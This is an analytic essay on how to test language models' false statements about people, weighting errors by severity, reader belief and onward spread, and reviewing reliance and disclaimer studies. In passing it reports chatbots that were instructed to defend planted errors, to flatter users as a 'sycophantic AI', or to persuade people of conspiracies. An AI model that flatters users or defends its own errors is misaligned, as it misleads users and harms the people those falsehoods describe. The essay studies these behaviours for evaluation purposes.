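For the hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and recorded whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. The section has no measure of major errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update, lists the same test as its only one for hallucinations, as does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra.

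In September, GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes on such conversations as its predecessor, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*. That is a large improvement, but a wrong date and an invented crime count equally towards it. The test can also miss false claims that users believe, because users can only flag errors they notice. A user who believed that the accountant was a fraudster would have had no reason to flag the claim, so the conversation would be in the test only if the user caught some other error in it.

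### Five statements about the accountant

Suppose five false statements about the accountant each appear in an otherwise correct biography. The table gives each statement a rough score on Wang's scale and another on a made-up scale of how much it would damage her if readers believed it. On the second scale, 0 is no damage, 1 is mild embarrassment, 2 is losing a client, 3 is losing her job and 4 is the end of her career.

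| False statement | Truth | Wang's scale | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| She graduated in 2011 | She graduated in 2009 | 1 | 0 |
| She comes from Belgium | She comes from the Netherlands | 2 | 0 |
| She wrote a textbook on tax law | The book does not exist | 3.5 | 1 |
| She took part in a fraud at her old firm | She reported the fraud | 3 | 4 |
| She was convicted of fraud in 2016 | She has never faced a charge | 3.5 | 4 |

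On Wang's scale, the imaginary textbook is as serious as the imaginary conviction, and more serious than the claim that turns a whistleblower into a criminal. The scale measures how badly an answer misleads someone who wants to know the facts, and it reserves its top scores for inventions. (This also weakens one of Wang's findings, that inventions make up 39 percent of the more serious errors and none of the mildest, since it is partly true by definition.)

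The choice of scale can change which model looks safer. Suppose one model makes the first three statements and another makes only the fourth. The first model has more errors (three against one) and a higher total on Wang's scale (6.5 against 3), but its total damage is lower (1 against 4). A test of false statements about people therefore needs a scale of damage to the person rather than a general scale of factual error.

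Adding up the scores is also a problem because it treats one false claim that someone was convicted of a crime as exactly as bad as four false claims that someone wrote a textbook. Few people would accept that, but they would disagree about whether the right number is forty or four thousand. A test can avoid the question by reporting how many statements score 3 or more. Testers then only have to agree on whether each statement reaches 3, although one that falls just short is not counted.

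Scoring severity doesn't require experiments on readers, but testers still have to judge how readers would react. A claim that the accountant attended a protest is harmless in one country but could lead to her arrest in another. Wang's scale also relies on assumptions about readers, since its level descriptions refer to whether a careful reader would be misled or a typical reader would rely on the claim.

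### When the worst claims are the least believed

Readers may not believe the most damaging statements. Most would probably doubt a chatbot's claim that the accountant poisoned three colleagues, or look for a news report. They would probably accept without checking a claim that her professional body once reprimanded her for late paperwork. Suppose the poisoning claim has a severity of 4 and is believed by 5 percent of readers, while the reprimand claim has a severity of 2 and is believed by 60 percent. The expected damage per reader is 0.2 for the poisoning claim and 1.2 for the reprimand claim, so a score based on severity alone ranks them in the wrong order.

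How much this matters depends on whether severity and belief go together. For any set of false statements with severity *s* and belief rate *b*,

average of (*s* × *b*) = (average *s*) × (average *b*) + covariance of *s* and *b*.

The covariance is negative if readers tend to disbelieve the more serious claims, and positive if they tend to believe them. If it is zero, and readers believe the same share of each model's false statements, then average severity ranks the models correctly and the tester doesn't need to measure belief. In the example, the average severity of 3 times the average belief rate of 0.325 is about 0.98. The true average damage is 0.7, so ignoring the covariance overstates it by about 40 percent. The ranking can be wrong if one model's accusations are far-fetched and another's are plausible.

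Wang and Doshi did not test whether readers believe serious claims less often than mild ones. Readers might, because they have more reason to check a shocking claim. But a false report of a crime can come with newspaper quotations, as Henderson and colleagues noted, and a mundane error rarely has so much apparent support.

Supporters of severity weighting can also reply that doubt does little to protect the person accused. As with a hedged accusation, an employer who thinks the fraud claim is probably false may still hire the other candidate. A belief rate would count that employer as not fooled.

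## The case for weighting errors by belief and repetition

A reputation is what other people think of someone. If a chatbot falsely reports that an accountant has a fraud conviction and nobody believes it, she keeps her clients and her job. The statement may upset her, but it can damage her reputation only if people believe it or at least start to wonder whether it is true. On this view, a test should estimate how many people a model misleads and how badly, which depends only partly on the number of false statements.

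Weighting by belief also changes what counts as an improvement. Developers who can't stop a model from making some kinds of false statement may still make readers less likely to believe them, for instance by having the model link to its sources or mark its guesses. An error count doesn't fall when they do this, but it does fall when they remove absurd errors that never fooled anyone.

### From one reader to a score

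Take one person who reads one false statement and believes it with probability *b*. Each believer convinces *r* more people on average, so we should expect *br* further believers in the next round, *br*² in the round after that, and so on. As long as *r* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and together they come to

*b* + *br* + *br*² + *br*³ + … = *b* ÷ (1 − *r*).

In the earlier example, with 1,000 readers, *b* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.2, the first 300 believers convince 60 more people. Those 60 convince 12, who convince two or three. The total is 1,000 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 375 believers.

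To score a model, a tester multiplies the believers per first reader by the number of first readers (*n*) and the severity of the statement (*s*), and adds up the results for all the model's false statements:

reliance-weighted score = sum of *n* × *s* × *b* ÷ (1 − *r*).

Usually only one person initially reads an answer in a private chat, but thousands may read a summary at the top of a page of search results.

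Adding up severity causes the same problem here as before. A tester can again avoid it by leaving *s* out and counting only the people who believe statements above a severity threshold. The result is easy to understand. For example, a tester could report that for every 1,000 answers a model gives, 12 people come to believe in a crime that never happened.

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that *r* is the same in every round, although people may be more eager to repeat something they read themselves than something they heard third-hand. If each first reader who believes the claim convinces 0.5 people, and each later believer convinces only 0.1, there will be about 1.56 believers in total for each first reader who believed it, compared with 2 if *r* stayed at 0.5.

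The formula is also accurate only if nobody corrects the claim and no reader is counted twice. In a small town or profession, a rumour keeps reaching the same people, so the formula overstates how many believe it. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, even though the number of people a real rumour can convince is finite.

Finally, this weighting counts all believers equally, though the accountant would much rather have ten strangers believe she was convicted than one employer. A tester could give more weight to people with power over her, but would have to know who they are.

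### A model with fewer errors can mislead more people

In this invented example, two models each give 1,000 answers about people. Every answer has one reader, and all the false statements are equally severe. Model A makes far more false statements than Model B, but most are so odd that few readers believe them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 40 | 15 |
| Belief rate (*b*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
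| First readers who believe one | 8 | 12 |
| Onward spread (*r*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Believers in total | 10 | 24 |

Model A's total is 40 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 10, and Model B's is 15 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 24. Model B misleads more than twice as many people, but an error count would make it look much safer.

Most of this comes from the difference in belief. Model B misleads more of its first readers, before anyone repeats anything. If *b* were 0.2 for both models, Model B would mislead only 6 people in total, and the error count would rank the two correctly despite the difference in *r*. If *r* were the same for both, it would multiply both totals by the same factor, and a tester who only wanted a ranking could ignore it.

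An error count picks the wrong model when the model with fewer errors misleads more people. Model A makes 2.7 times as many errors as Model B, but each of Model B's errors produces 6.4 times as many believers, so Model B misleads about 2.4 times as many people. Model B would have to cut its errors from 15 to about 6 to mislead as few people as Model A. Model A would still rank worse if its false statements were, on average, more than 2.4 times as damaging as Model B's.

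Real models may differ much less than this, but a model like B could plausibly come about if developers learn about errors from users' complaints, as in OpenAI's test of flagged conversations. Users mainly report the errors they didn't believe. If developers fix those, the model will make fewer errors, and readers will believe a larger share of the ones that remain.

### Social media companies count views

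Social media companies faced a similar choice between counting bad posts and measuring their effects. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) compares one piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes with another seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook considers the first far worse, although each is one post.

Facebook's measure, *prevalence*, is the share of views on Facebook that go to content that breaks its rules. Reviewers judge a sample of views instead of a sample of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. Facebook (2019) compares measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

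YouTube's equivalent is the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company has reviewers check the videos from a sample of views, then estimates the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam.

Both companies measure rule-breaking rather than falsehood. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) applies the same idea to false and misleading posts. The fact-checking group and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on subjects that attract misinformation, such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. The posts came from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain and had some 18 billion views. For each platform in each country, the researchers drew a random sample of 500 posts, weighted by views, and professional fact-checkers judged them.

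About 25 percent of the TikTok sample was misinformation, compared with 15 percent for Facebook, 12 for YouTube, 11 for X, 8 for Instagram and 1 for LinkedIn. These are shares of what people saw on the chosen subjects, not of everything on each platform.

The figures for Facebook, X and Instagram had changed little since the first round, in spring 2025, which suggests that a measure weighted by audience can be reasonably stable. Engagement is closer to repetition than views are, but it was less stable. In the first round, accounts on X that repeatedly posted misinformation received about 4 times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar following. By October they received about 10 times as much.

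View-based measures can also change when the content hasn't. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, which Meta attributed to better training and procedures for reviewers in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its gambling rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Error counts have the same weakness, since they depend on who marks the answers and by what rules.

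A view count includes the first readers (*n*) and some of the effect of repetition (*r*), because people who see a post after a friend shares it also count as viewers. It doesn't measure belief (*b*), since someone who laughs at a false post counts as much as someone who believes it.

An AI company could use its own records to measure how often users see false statements about people. In a random sample of answers about people from real conversations, the people users ask about most will appear most often. Outsiders would need the company's help to do this, and they may not get it. When Science Feedback asked six social media platforms for random samples of public posts, only LinkedIn supplied one.

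### How fact-checkers choose what to check

Fact-checkers can't check everything, so they have to decide which falsehoods matter most. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires organisations that want the International Fact-Checking Network's badge to choose claims mainly for their reach and importance.

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries about how they prioritize claims. All gave priority to claims that could lead to physical harm. One, from South Africa, described considering both how widespread a claim is and how much it would harm each person who acted on it, since even a small harm adds up if many people act. This is close to multiplying the harm to each person by the number of people harmed. Few had a systematic method, and most decided case by case, often after talking to colleagues.

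The researchers then developed a questionnaire called FABLE to make these decisions more consistent. Its five headings are social fragmentation, actionability (whether the message spurs people to harmful action), believability, likelihood of spread, and exploitativeness (whether the message preys on fear or weakness). Believability and likelihood of spread correspond roughly to *b* and *r*. Fact-checkers estimate them from signs such as the source's number of followers and history of spreading rumours.

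One sign that a false claim is believable is that little good public information refutes it. This partly answers the complaint that weighting by belief favours film stars over accountants. Millions of people know enough about a film star to doubt an invented conviction, and a reporter would soon debunk it. Hardly anyone knows enough about an accountant to doubt one, and a reader who looks her up may find nothing either way. So *b* is probably higher for her, though *n* and *r* are probably lower. The score would still neglect her if the lower *n* and *r* outweighed the higher *b*. A tester can remove the effect of fame on *n* by assuming one reader per answer, as in the example of Models A and B.

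FABLE deliberately does not produce a single score. Sehat and colleagues compare a widely shared claim that women who have a COVID-19 vaccine can't get pregnant with a politician's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Both are likely to spread, but the vaccine claim may be more believable, while the accusation may do more to undermine trust in elections. Which to check first depends partly on how an organisation weighs harm to many people's health against harm to one person's reputation, and the researchers don't think a formula can settle that. A fact-checker who reviewed the questionnaire also warned them against adding up the scores for the five headings.

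This is a good reason not to use one number for every kind of misinformation. It is a weaker objection to a test that covers only false statements about people, where most of the harm is to reputations. Sehat and colleagues themselves think degrees of urgency are easier to define within one category of harm than across several.

### Scoring models by what readers do

Fact-checkers guess how believable a statement is, but a few researchers have measured how people respond to what a model writes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that such measurements should be central to language model research.

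In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the opening words of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer itself. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look up the answer later for no points. The researchers took the openings from phrases that real models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, often used. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants, all in the United States.

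The same wording had different effects depending on the agent's other openings and the subject. Players relied on moderately confident openings, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", about five percentage points more often when the agent's other openings were hesitant than when they were very confident. They relied on confident openings for 90 percent of college mathematics questions and 83 percent of law questions, and on hesitant openings for 15 and 7 percent.

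So a tester can't work out *b* from a statement's wording alone, because *b* also depends on the subject and the model's usual style. Two models could produce the same false statement in the same words, yet more readers might believe it from one than from the other. This supports measuring belief separately for each model.

Some of the other results are weaker than they sound. Zhou and colleagues report that people rely 30 percent more on models they see as more competent, but this is a correlation between players' opinions of an agent and their behaviour. The researchers themselves varied whether the agent greeted the player ("I'm happy to help!"), and greetings raised reliance by less than two percent on average.

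The game's main limitation for false statements about people is that the players never saw the answers, so it measures how far they trust a tone of voice. It can't show whether they would doubt that the accountant poisoned three colleagues but accept that she was late with her paperwork. The game also needs human players. When *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) replaced them with language models, one model's reliance rates were still off by 20 percentage points on average after the researchers gave it a variety of personas.

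*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) comes closest to multiplying an error rate by *b*. Its measure, "overreliance risk", is the rate at which a model is confidently wrong multiplied by the rate at which people rely on its confident wording. On average, people relied on such wording about 65 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, the risk was nearly 10 percent across languages. The calculation assumes that people rely on a confident wrong answer as often as on a confident right one, which may be roughly true for trivia but is doubtful for a shocking accusation. The measure also leaves out repetition and severity.

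*Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a safety evaluation that rates how likely an answer is to harm a particular user and how severe the harm would be, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt would get a 7 for likelihood. Similar ratings could work for a false statement about the accountant, but she isn't the user, so the likelihood of harm would depend on what somebody else believes about her.

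### Belief as a matter of degree

A belief rate misses readers who are merely left in doubt, such as the employer who passes over the accountant to be safe. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoid this problem by measuring belief as a probability. Readers of a model's text later answer a related question by giving a probability for each possible answer. The model is *linguistically calibrated* if these probabilities are calibrated, so that answers readers consider 40 percent likely are correct 40 percent of the time.

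During training, the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. Suppose the question is whether the accountant has a fraud conviction, and the correct answer is no. (The probabilities here are invented.)

| What the biography contains | Reader's probability that she has no conviction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A confident claim that she was convicted | 5% | −3.00 |
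| A claim that she may have been convicted | 70% | −0.36 |
| Nothing about a conviction | 99% | −0.01 |

The hedged claim carries a much smaller penalty than the confident one, whereas a belief rate might count it as harmless.

Band and colleagues used this method to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They sampled many of its answers to the same request and had another model summarise them, with the confidence of each claim depending on how often it appeared. They trained Llama to write in the style of these summaries, then rewarded it for paragraphs that helped a reader, or a model standing in for one, give calibrated answers. The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions trained to be factual, and about as accurate. The improvement also held for biographies, which had not been part of the training.

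Good calibration doesn't always protect the person a model describes. If one accountant in a hundred has a fraud conviction, a model could add "there is a 1 percent chance that she has been convicted of fraud" to every accountant's biography and be perfectly calibrated. For every accountant with a conviction, ninety-nine innocent ones would have the word "fraud" in their biographies. A reader who already knew the odds would learn nothing, but most readers would probably wonder why the model mentioned it.

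### The System Hallucination Scale

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) argue in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that whether a hallucination causes harm depends on how the text relates to the reader. The usual categories of hallucination describe how the text relates to a source or to the facts. A hedged falsehood that a user notices and discounts differs in this respect from a confident one that the user acts on, even if an annotator would give both the same label.

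Their scale is a questionnaire that people fill in after using a chatbot, and it takes about four minutes. It covers five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation, and whether the chatbot improved its answers when asked. Each topic has one favourable and one unfavourable statement, which users rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a topic is

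(rating of the favourable statement − rating of the unfavourable statement) ÷ 4,

and the overall score is the average of the five, so it lies between −1 and 1. On deceptive presentation, for example, the favourable statement is that false information was easy to recognise, and the unfavourable one is that the chatbot presented it in a confident and misleading way. Someone who rates them −1 and +2 gives the chatbot −0.75 for that topic.

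In late 2025, 193 people who did not work in AI each tried two of five systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek), for a total of 386 evaluations. Trained students helped them ask each system at least three questions about things they knew and at least three trick questions. One participant asked for an account of the career of Alistair Finch, a chemist from a novel, and for three quotations from journal articles that criticised his work.

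The average overall score was 0.24, with 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for deceptive presentation. Participants agreed in 44 percent of the evaluations that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way, but in only 23 percent that it had often produced false information. So participants seem to have been more troubled by how the chatbots presented errors than by how often they made them. The trick questions probably made all the scores worse than they would be in ordinary use.

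Participants' answers to the ten statements were consistent with each other, which is some evidence that the questionnaire measures something real. But nobody checked whether the chatbots' answers were true, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the questionnaire's scores with any objective measure of hallucination. They have proposed a study of at least 200 recorded conversations to make that comparison. If the overall score's correlation with factual accuracy were below 0.20, they think the scale would need to be renamed or redesigned.

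They also point out that users can't report errors they don't notice, so a chatbot that is confidently and undetectably wrong will get a good score. This is a serious problem for using the scale to estimate belief. In the invented example, Model A's readers disbelieve 32 of its 40 false statements, while Model B's readers disbelieve only 3 of its 15. Model A would probably get the worse score, even though Model B misleads more people.

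Testers can estimate how many errors readers believed by combining readers' reports with an independent error count. If testers knew that Model A had made 40 errors and its readers had caught 32, they could infer that readers believed the other 8. The same calculation would give 12 for Model B. Müller and colleagues recommend reporting scores on their scale alongside automated accuracy measures, but the questionnaire doesn't record which errors a user caught, so testers would have to ask about each statement separately.

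### What is still missing

No published test applies the full reliance-weighted score to false statements about people.

*Apertus 1.5* reports a test on private people that took some account of readers by considering disclaimers and whether an answer pointed to anyone real, but it did not measure what readers believed. The developers decided that the results were no reason to block the model's release, because it did better than other widely used open models. That comparison could look different if readers could more easily recognize the other models' statements as false.

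A tester could estimate *b* for such statements by showing them to people and asking what they believe, as Band and colleagues did with other kinds of text. Estimating *r* is harder because an AI company can't see what the employer tells a colleague about the accountant, whereas a social media company can see when a user shares a post.

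## How often readers believe a wrong answer

The case for measuring belief depends on readers believing some false statements, or some models' false statements, more than others. Researchers have studied for decades how people respond to machines' errors, because pilots and doctors relied on automated warnings long before people relied on chatbots.

A pilot who relies on a warning system may miss a fault that the system fails to report, or shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. Similarly, a doctor may overlook a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared, or withhold a suitable drug because of a false alert. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9 percent when software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable.

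A false report that an accountant has a fraud conviction is like a false alarm, because it does harm when somebody acts on it. A biography that leaves out the fact that the police arrested the wrong woman is more like a missing alert. Most experiments with language models use wrong answers rather than incomplete ones, so they are better evidence about false reports than about omissions.

Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. But in an experiment with a similar program, participants rarely changed their own predictions after seeing the program's. They had made their predictions first, and they knew the program was wrong about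 a third of the time.

### Errors that reach the finished work

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and tracked whether they ended up in users' work. The 77 participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The errors were plausible, such as a claim in the chatbot's summary of the article that sneezing flushes out cells (it flushes out particulates).

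For the ranking task, the researchers compared people's results with and without the chatbot. For the summary and travel tasks, they counted how many of the planted errors (11 and 20, respectively) remained in the final version. They wanted to find out what people who keep errors do differently, not to estimate how often people believe errors. In the travel task, participants who kept many errors typically pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few pasted one to three a minute and sometimes edited them afterwards. In the ranking task, a small group hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but then adopted its answers anyway.

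The set-up made errors hard to avoid. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot, gave them only 15 minutes for each task, and told the model to defend its errors if challenged. People can also paste a claim without believing it. Someone who copies a wrong museum price, for example, may never have wondered whether it was right. Whether the person believed the claim would matter little to the accountant, because an assistant could paste her invented conviction into a file for the employer without believing it, and it would still reach the employer.

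### Some readers check everything and others nothing

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers were wrong. One question, for example, was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The chatbot's answer was the malaria mosquito, but the correct answer is a tigress from Champawat, India. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

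Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 opened them for none. Whether someone opened these pages depended mostly on the person, and hardly at all on the question or on whether the chatbot was right.

People also differed greatly in how readily they accepted wrong answers. The researchers' estimates, converted into percentages, imply that a typical participant would accept a typical wrong answer about 35 percent of the time. The figure is 12 percent for participants one standard deviation less inclined to agree and 69 percent for those one standard deviation more inclined. It is 23 percent for questions one standard deviation less convincing and 51 percent for those one standard deviation more convincing.

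Differences between people matter less for a test that compares models, as long as the same mix of trusting and sceptical readers sees each model's answers. The range between questions, from 23 to 51 percent, would be large enough to matter, but it comes from six trivia questions that the researchers chose because they were confusing in similar ways. A random set of false statements about people might vary much more.

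### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Half of the participants in that experiment used a warm chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". The other half saw the same answers in a neutral style. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. By the same conversion, a typical participant would accept a typical wrong answer 53 percent of the time from the warm chatbot and 35 percent of the time from the neutral one. Warmth had no clear effect on how much people checked the answers, so a drop in checking doesn't seem to explain the difference.

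The evidence on tone is mixed, though. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to AI errors. It includes an experiment by Pak and colleagues, which found that a polite AI made people less susceptible to hallucinations. Politeness and warmth are not quite the same, and testers would need to know why they had opposite effects before using tone to predict whether readers will believe an answer.

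Explanations have a more consistent effect. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI verdict and could revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A verdict of "true" raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32.

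Wrong verdicts had an even larger effect on true headlines. A verdict of "false" lowered belief in them by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. If this carries over to claims about people, a model might do more damage by wrongly denying that the accountant is qualified than by inventing something about her. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing, but participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly less likely to be misled. The researchers selected the best of GPT-3's explanations, so these results don't show the effect of an average one.

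In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised their students effectively, sometimes with advice from GPT-4. When that advice was wrong, 65 to 84 percent of the participants' judgements were also wrong, depending on the type of participant and the format of the advice. Participants followed wrong advice more often when it came with a written explanation, but not when it came with highlighted parts of the tutor's reply.

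Without any advice, though, people got 52 to 54 percent of the same cases wrong, so the AI was responsible for only part of their errors. A belief rate needs this comparison if readers might have guessed wrong on their own. The comparison matters less for an invented conviction, because almost nobody would think the accountant had one without being told.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in Blanchard and colleagues' review, citing sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because sources make checking easier. But readers have to open the sources, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages that participants visited came from links in the chatbot's answers. A citation that nobody follows could even make a false claim more believable, as the invented *Washington Post* article about Jonathan Turley might have done.

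Expressions of uncertainty can greatly reduce reliance, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game. Blanchard and colleagues also cite work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the confidence in a model's explanations matched its actual confidence. However, Yazan and colleagues report that in a medical experiment with various expressions of uncertainty, people with access to an AI system were still less accurate overall than people without one.

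*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can persuade people of falsehoods when researchers instruct them to. The paper also takes seriously the possibility that false claims are less persuasive than true ones, because there is usually less evidence for them, and cites research showing that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But a conspiracy theory needs an argument, while a reader only has to accept a plausible sentence to believe that an accountant has a criminal conviction.

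### Doubt, checking and reliance

Someone can doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or rely on it despite doubting it. Blanchard and colleagues separate *skepticism* (recognising that an answer may be wrong), *verification* (checking it against another source) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When an intervention reduces reliance, researchers usually can't tell whether people became more suspicious, checked more, or were just discouraged from using the answers.

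People's opinions of a chatbot are a poor substitute for these measurements. In a study of car shopping, participants who searched with a language model were more satisfied with the experience than those who used ordinary search, even when they made worse decisions.

Checking a claim doesn't always help either. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching the web about false or misleading news articles made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate them as true. Someone who looks up the accountant might find a namesake who does have a conviction.

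For false statements about people, reliance arguably matters more than belief, because an employer can act on a claim without believing it, for example by passing over an accountant just to be safe.

### Disclaimers

The evidence suggests that general disclaimers, though easy to add, do little to reduce belief in wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. They also cite an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general, but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

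Most of the other results are similar. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues told some of 508 participants that the data behind a chatbot was uncertain, then showed them what it had written about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The warning didn't significantly affect how credible they found the information. That depended mainly on their existing attitudes. Bo and colleagues, whose study is also in Blanchard and colleagues' review, gave 400 people right and wrong advice on logic and estimation problems. A permanent disclaimer reduced overreliance in some cases but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad.

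*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether labels change how a flattering chatbot affects people's views of real disputes. Researchers recruited 2,800 people and had those who had been in a dispute with someone discuss it with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some users saw no label, while others saw one that identified the chatbot as AI, warned that it flatters people, or warned of both the flattery and the harm it can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on whether they felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends, so the warnings presumably did not help the other person in the dispute.

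More specific warnings look more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues told users where an AI system tends to fail, the users became better at spotting its errors in three kinds of task. A chatbot could warn that it often gets facts wrong about people with little public record, and show the warning only with answers about such people. This would probably work better than a warning at the bottom of every page, but none of these experiments tested it.

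A tester who counts disclaimers in a model's favour, as the *Apertus 1.5* developers did, should first find out whether the disclaimers make any difference to readers.

### Accusing people of lying

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to false statements about people. Participants each wrote one true and one false account of their weekend plans. Then 2,040 American judges each read one account and decided whether it was a lie, earning £0.50 if they were correct. The judges knew that half of the accounts were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

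The researchers trained an AI system to tell the true accounts from the false ones. It was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for judges working alone. It caught 81 percent of the lies but also labelled 47 percent of the true accounts as lies, which means it made false statements about nearly half of the honest writers, who were real but anonymous people.

Some judges had no AI, some saw its verdict whether they wanted it or not, and some could buy the verdict for £0.05:

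| | Judges who accused the author | Judges who accused after seeing a verdict of "lie" | Honest authors accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 19% | – | 23% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30% | 40% | 24% |
| Verdict available to buy | 32% | 85% | 31% |

The last column is calculated from the researchers' figures for how many accusations were correct, and its results look less alarming than those in the first column. When every judge saw the verdict, accusations rose by more than half, but nearly all the extra ones were against liars. When judges could buy the verdict, they accused honest authors more often, though with about 255 of those authors in each group, the difference is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

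About a third of the judges with the option bought the verdict, and when it was "lie", 85 percent of them made the accusation. They don't seem to have been more inclined to accuse people anyway. In a fourth group, judges could ask to buy the verdict but never received it. Judges who asked for it accused the author 28 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who didn't, a difference that could be chance. But buyers may well have been more willing to follow an algorithm. The researchers calculate that their results fit a simple pattern in which people who wouldn't have asked for the verdict ignore it when they see it.

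Readers might believe the same false statement more often in a chat than in an AI summary above their search results, because someone who sees the summary may not have wanted an answer from an AI. An employer who asks a chatbot about the accountant has requested one. A tester could check this by showing the same statements in both settings.

In the experiment, an AI verdict of "lie" changed judges' decisions more than a verdict of "true". Among judges who saw the verdict without asking for it, 40 percent accused the author of lying after a "lie" verdict, compared with 19 percent of judges without AI. After a "true" verdict, 87 percent treated the author as honest, compared with 81 percent without AI. Judges followed "true" verdicts more often, which looks like a reluctance to accuse, but most judges treated the author as honest even without AI.

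Following the AI was also reasonable. The judges had learned that it was better than people at this task, and 63 percent of its "lie" verdicts were correct, so a judge who wanted the £0.50 should have followed them. Likewise, someone who believes a chatbot's false report of a conviction may be trusting a source that has usually been right. That makes such errors harder to prevent by educating users better.

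The experiment is a limited model of defamation. Lying about weekend plans is trivial compared with fraud, the judges had no other information, and the AI gave only a label, without the details and citations of a chatbot's answer.

Agudo and colleagues' own experiments involved more serious accusations. In the first, 150 people in Spain considered cases of homicide, threats and trespassing, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the rating before they gave their own judgement, and the rest saw it afterwards. In both this experiment and a second one, wrong ratings made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when the ratings came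 first.

The AI swayed these participants even though they had evidence of innocence or guilt. An employer who has only a name and a chatbot's answer has less evidence to weigh against a false claim. The employer may be harder to mislead after reading the accountant's references, so the belief rate for the same statement could depend on when in the hiring process the employer asks the chatbot.

### False memories of a crime

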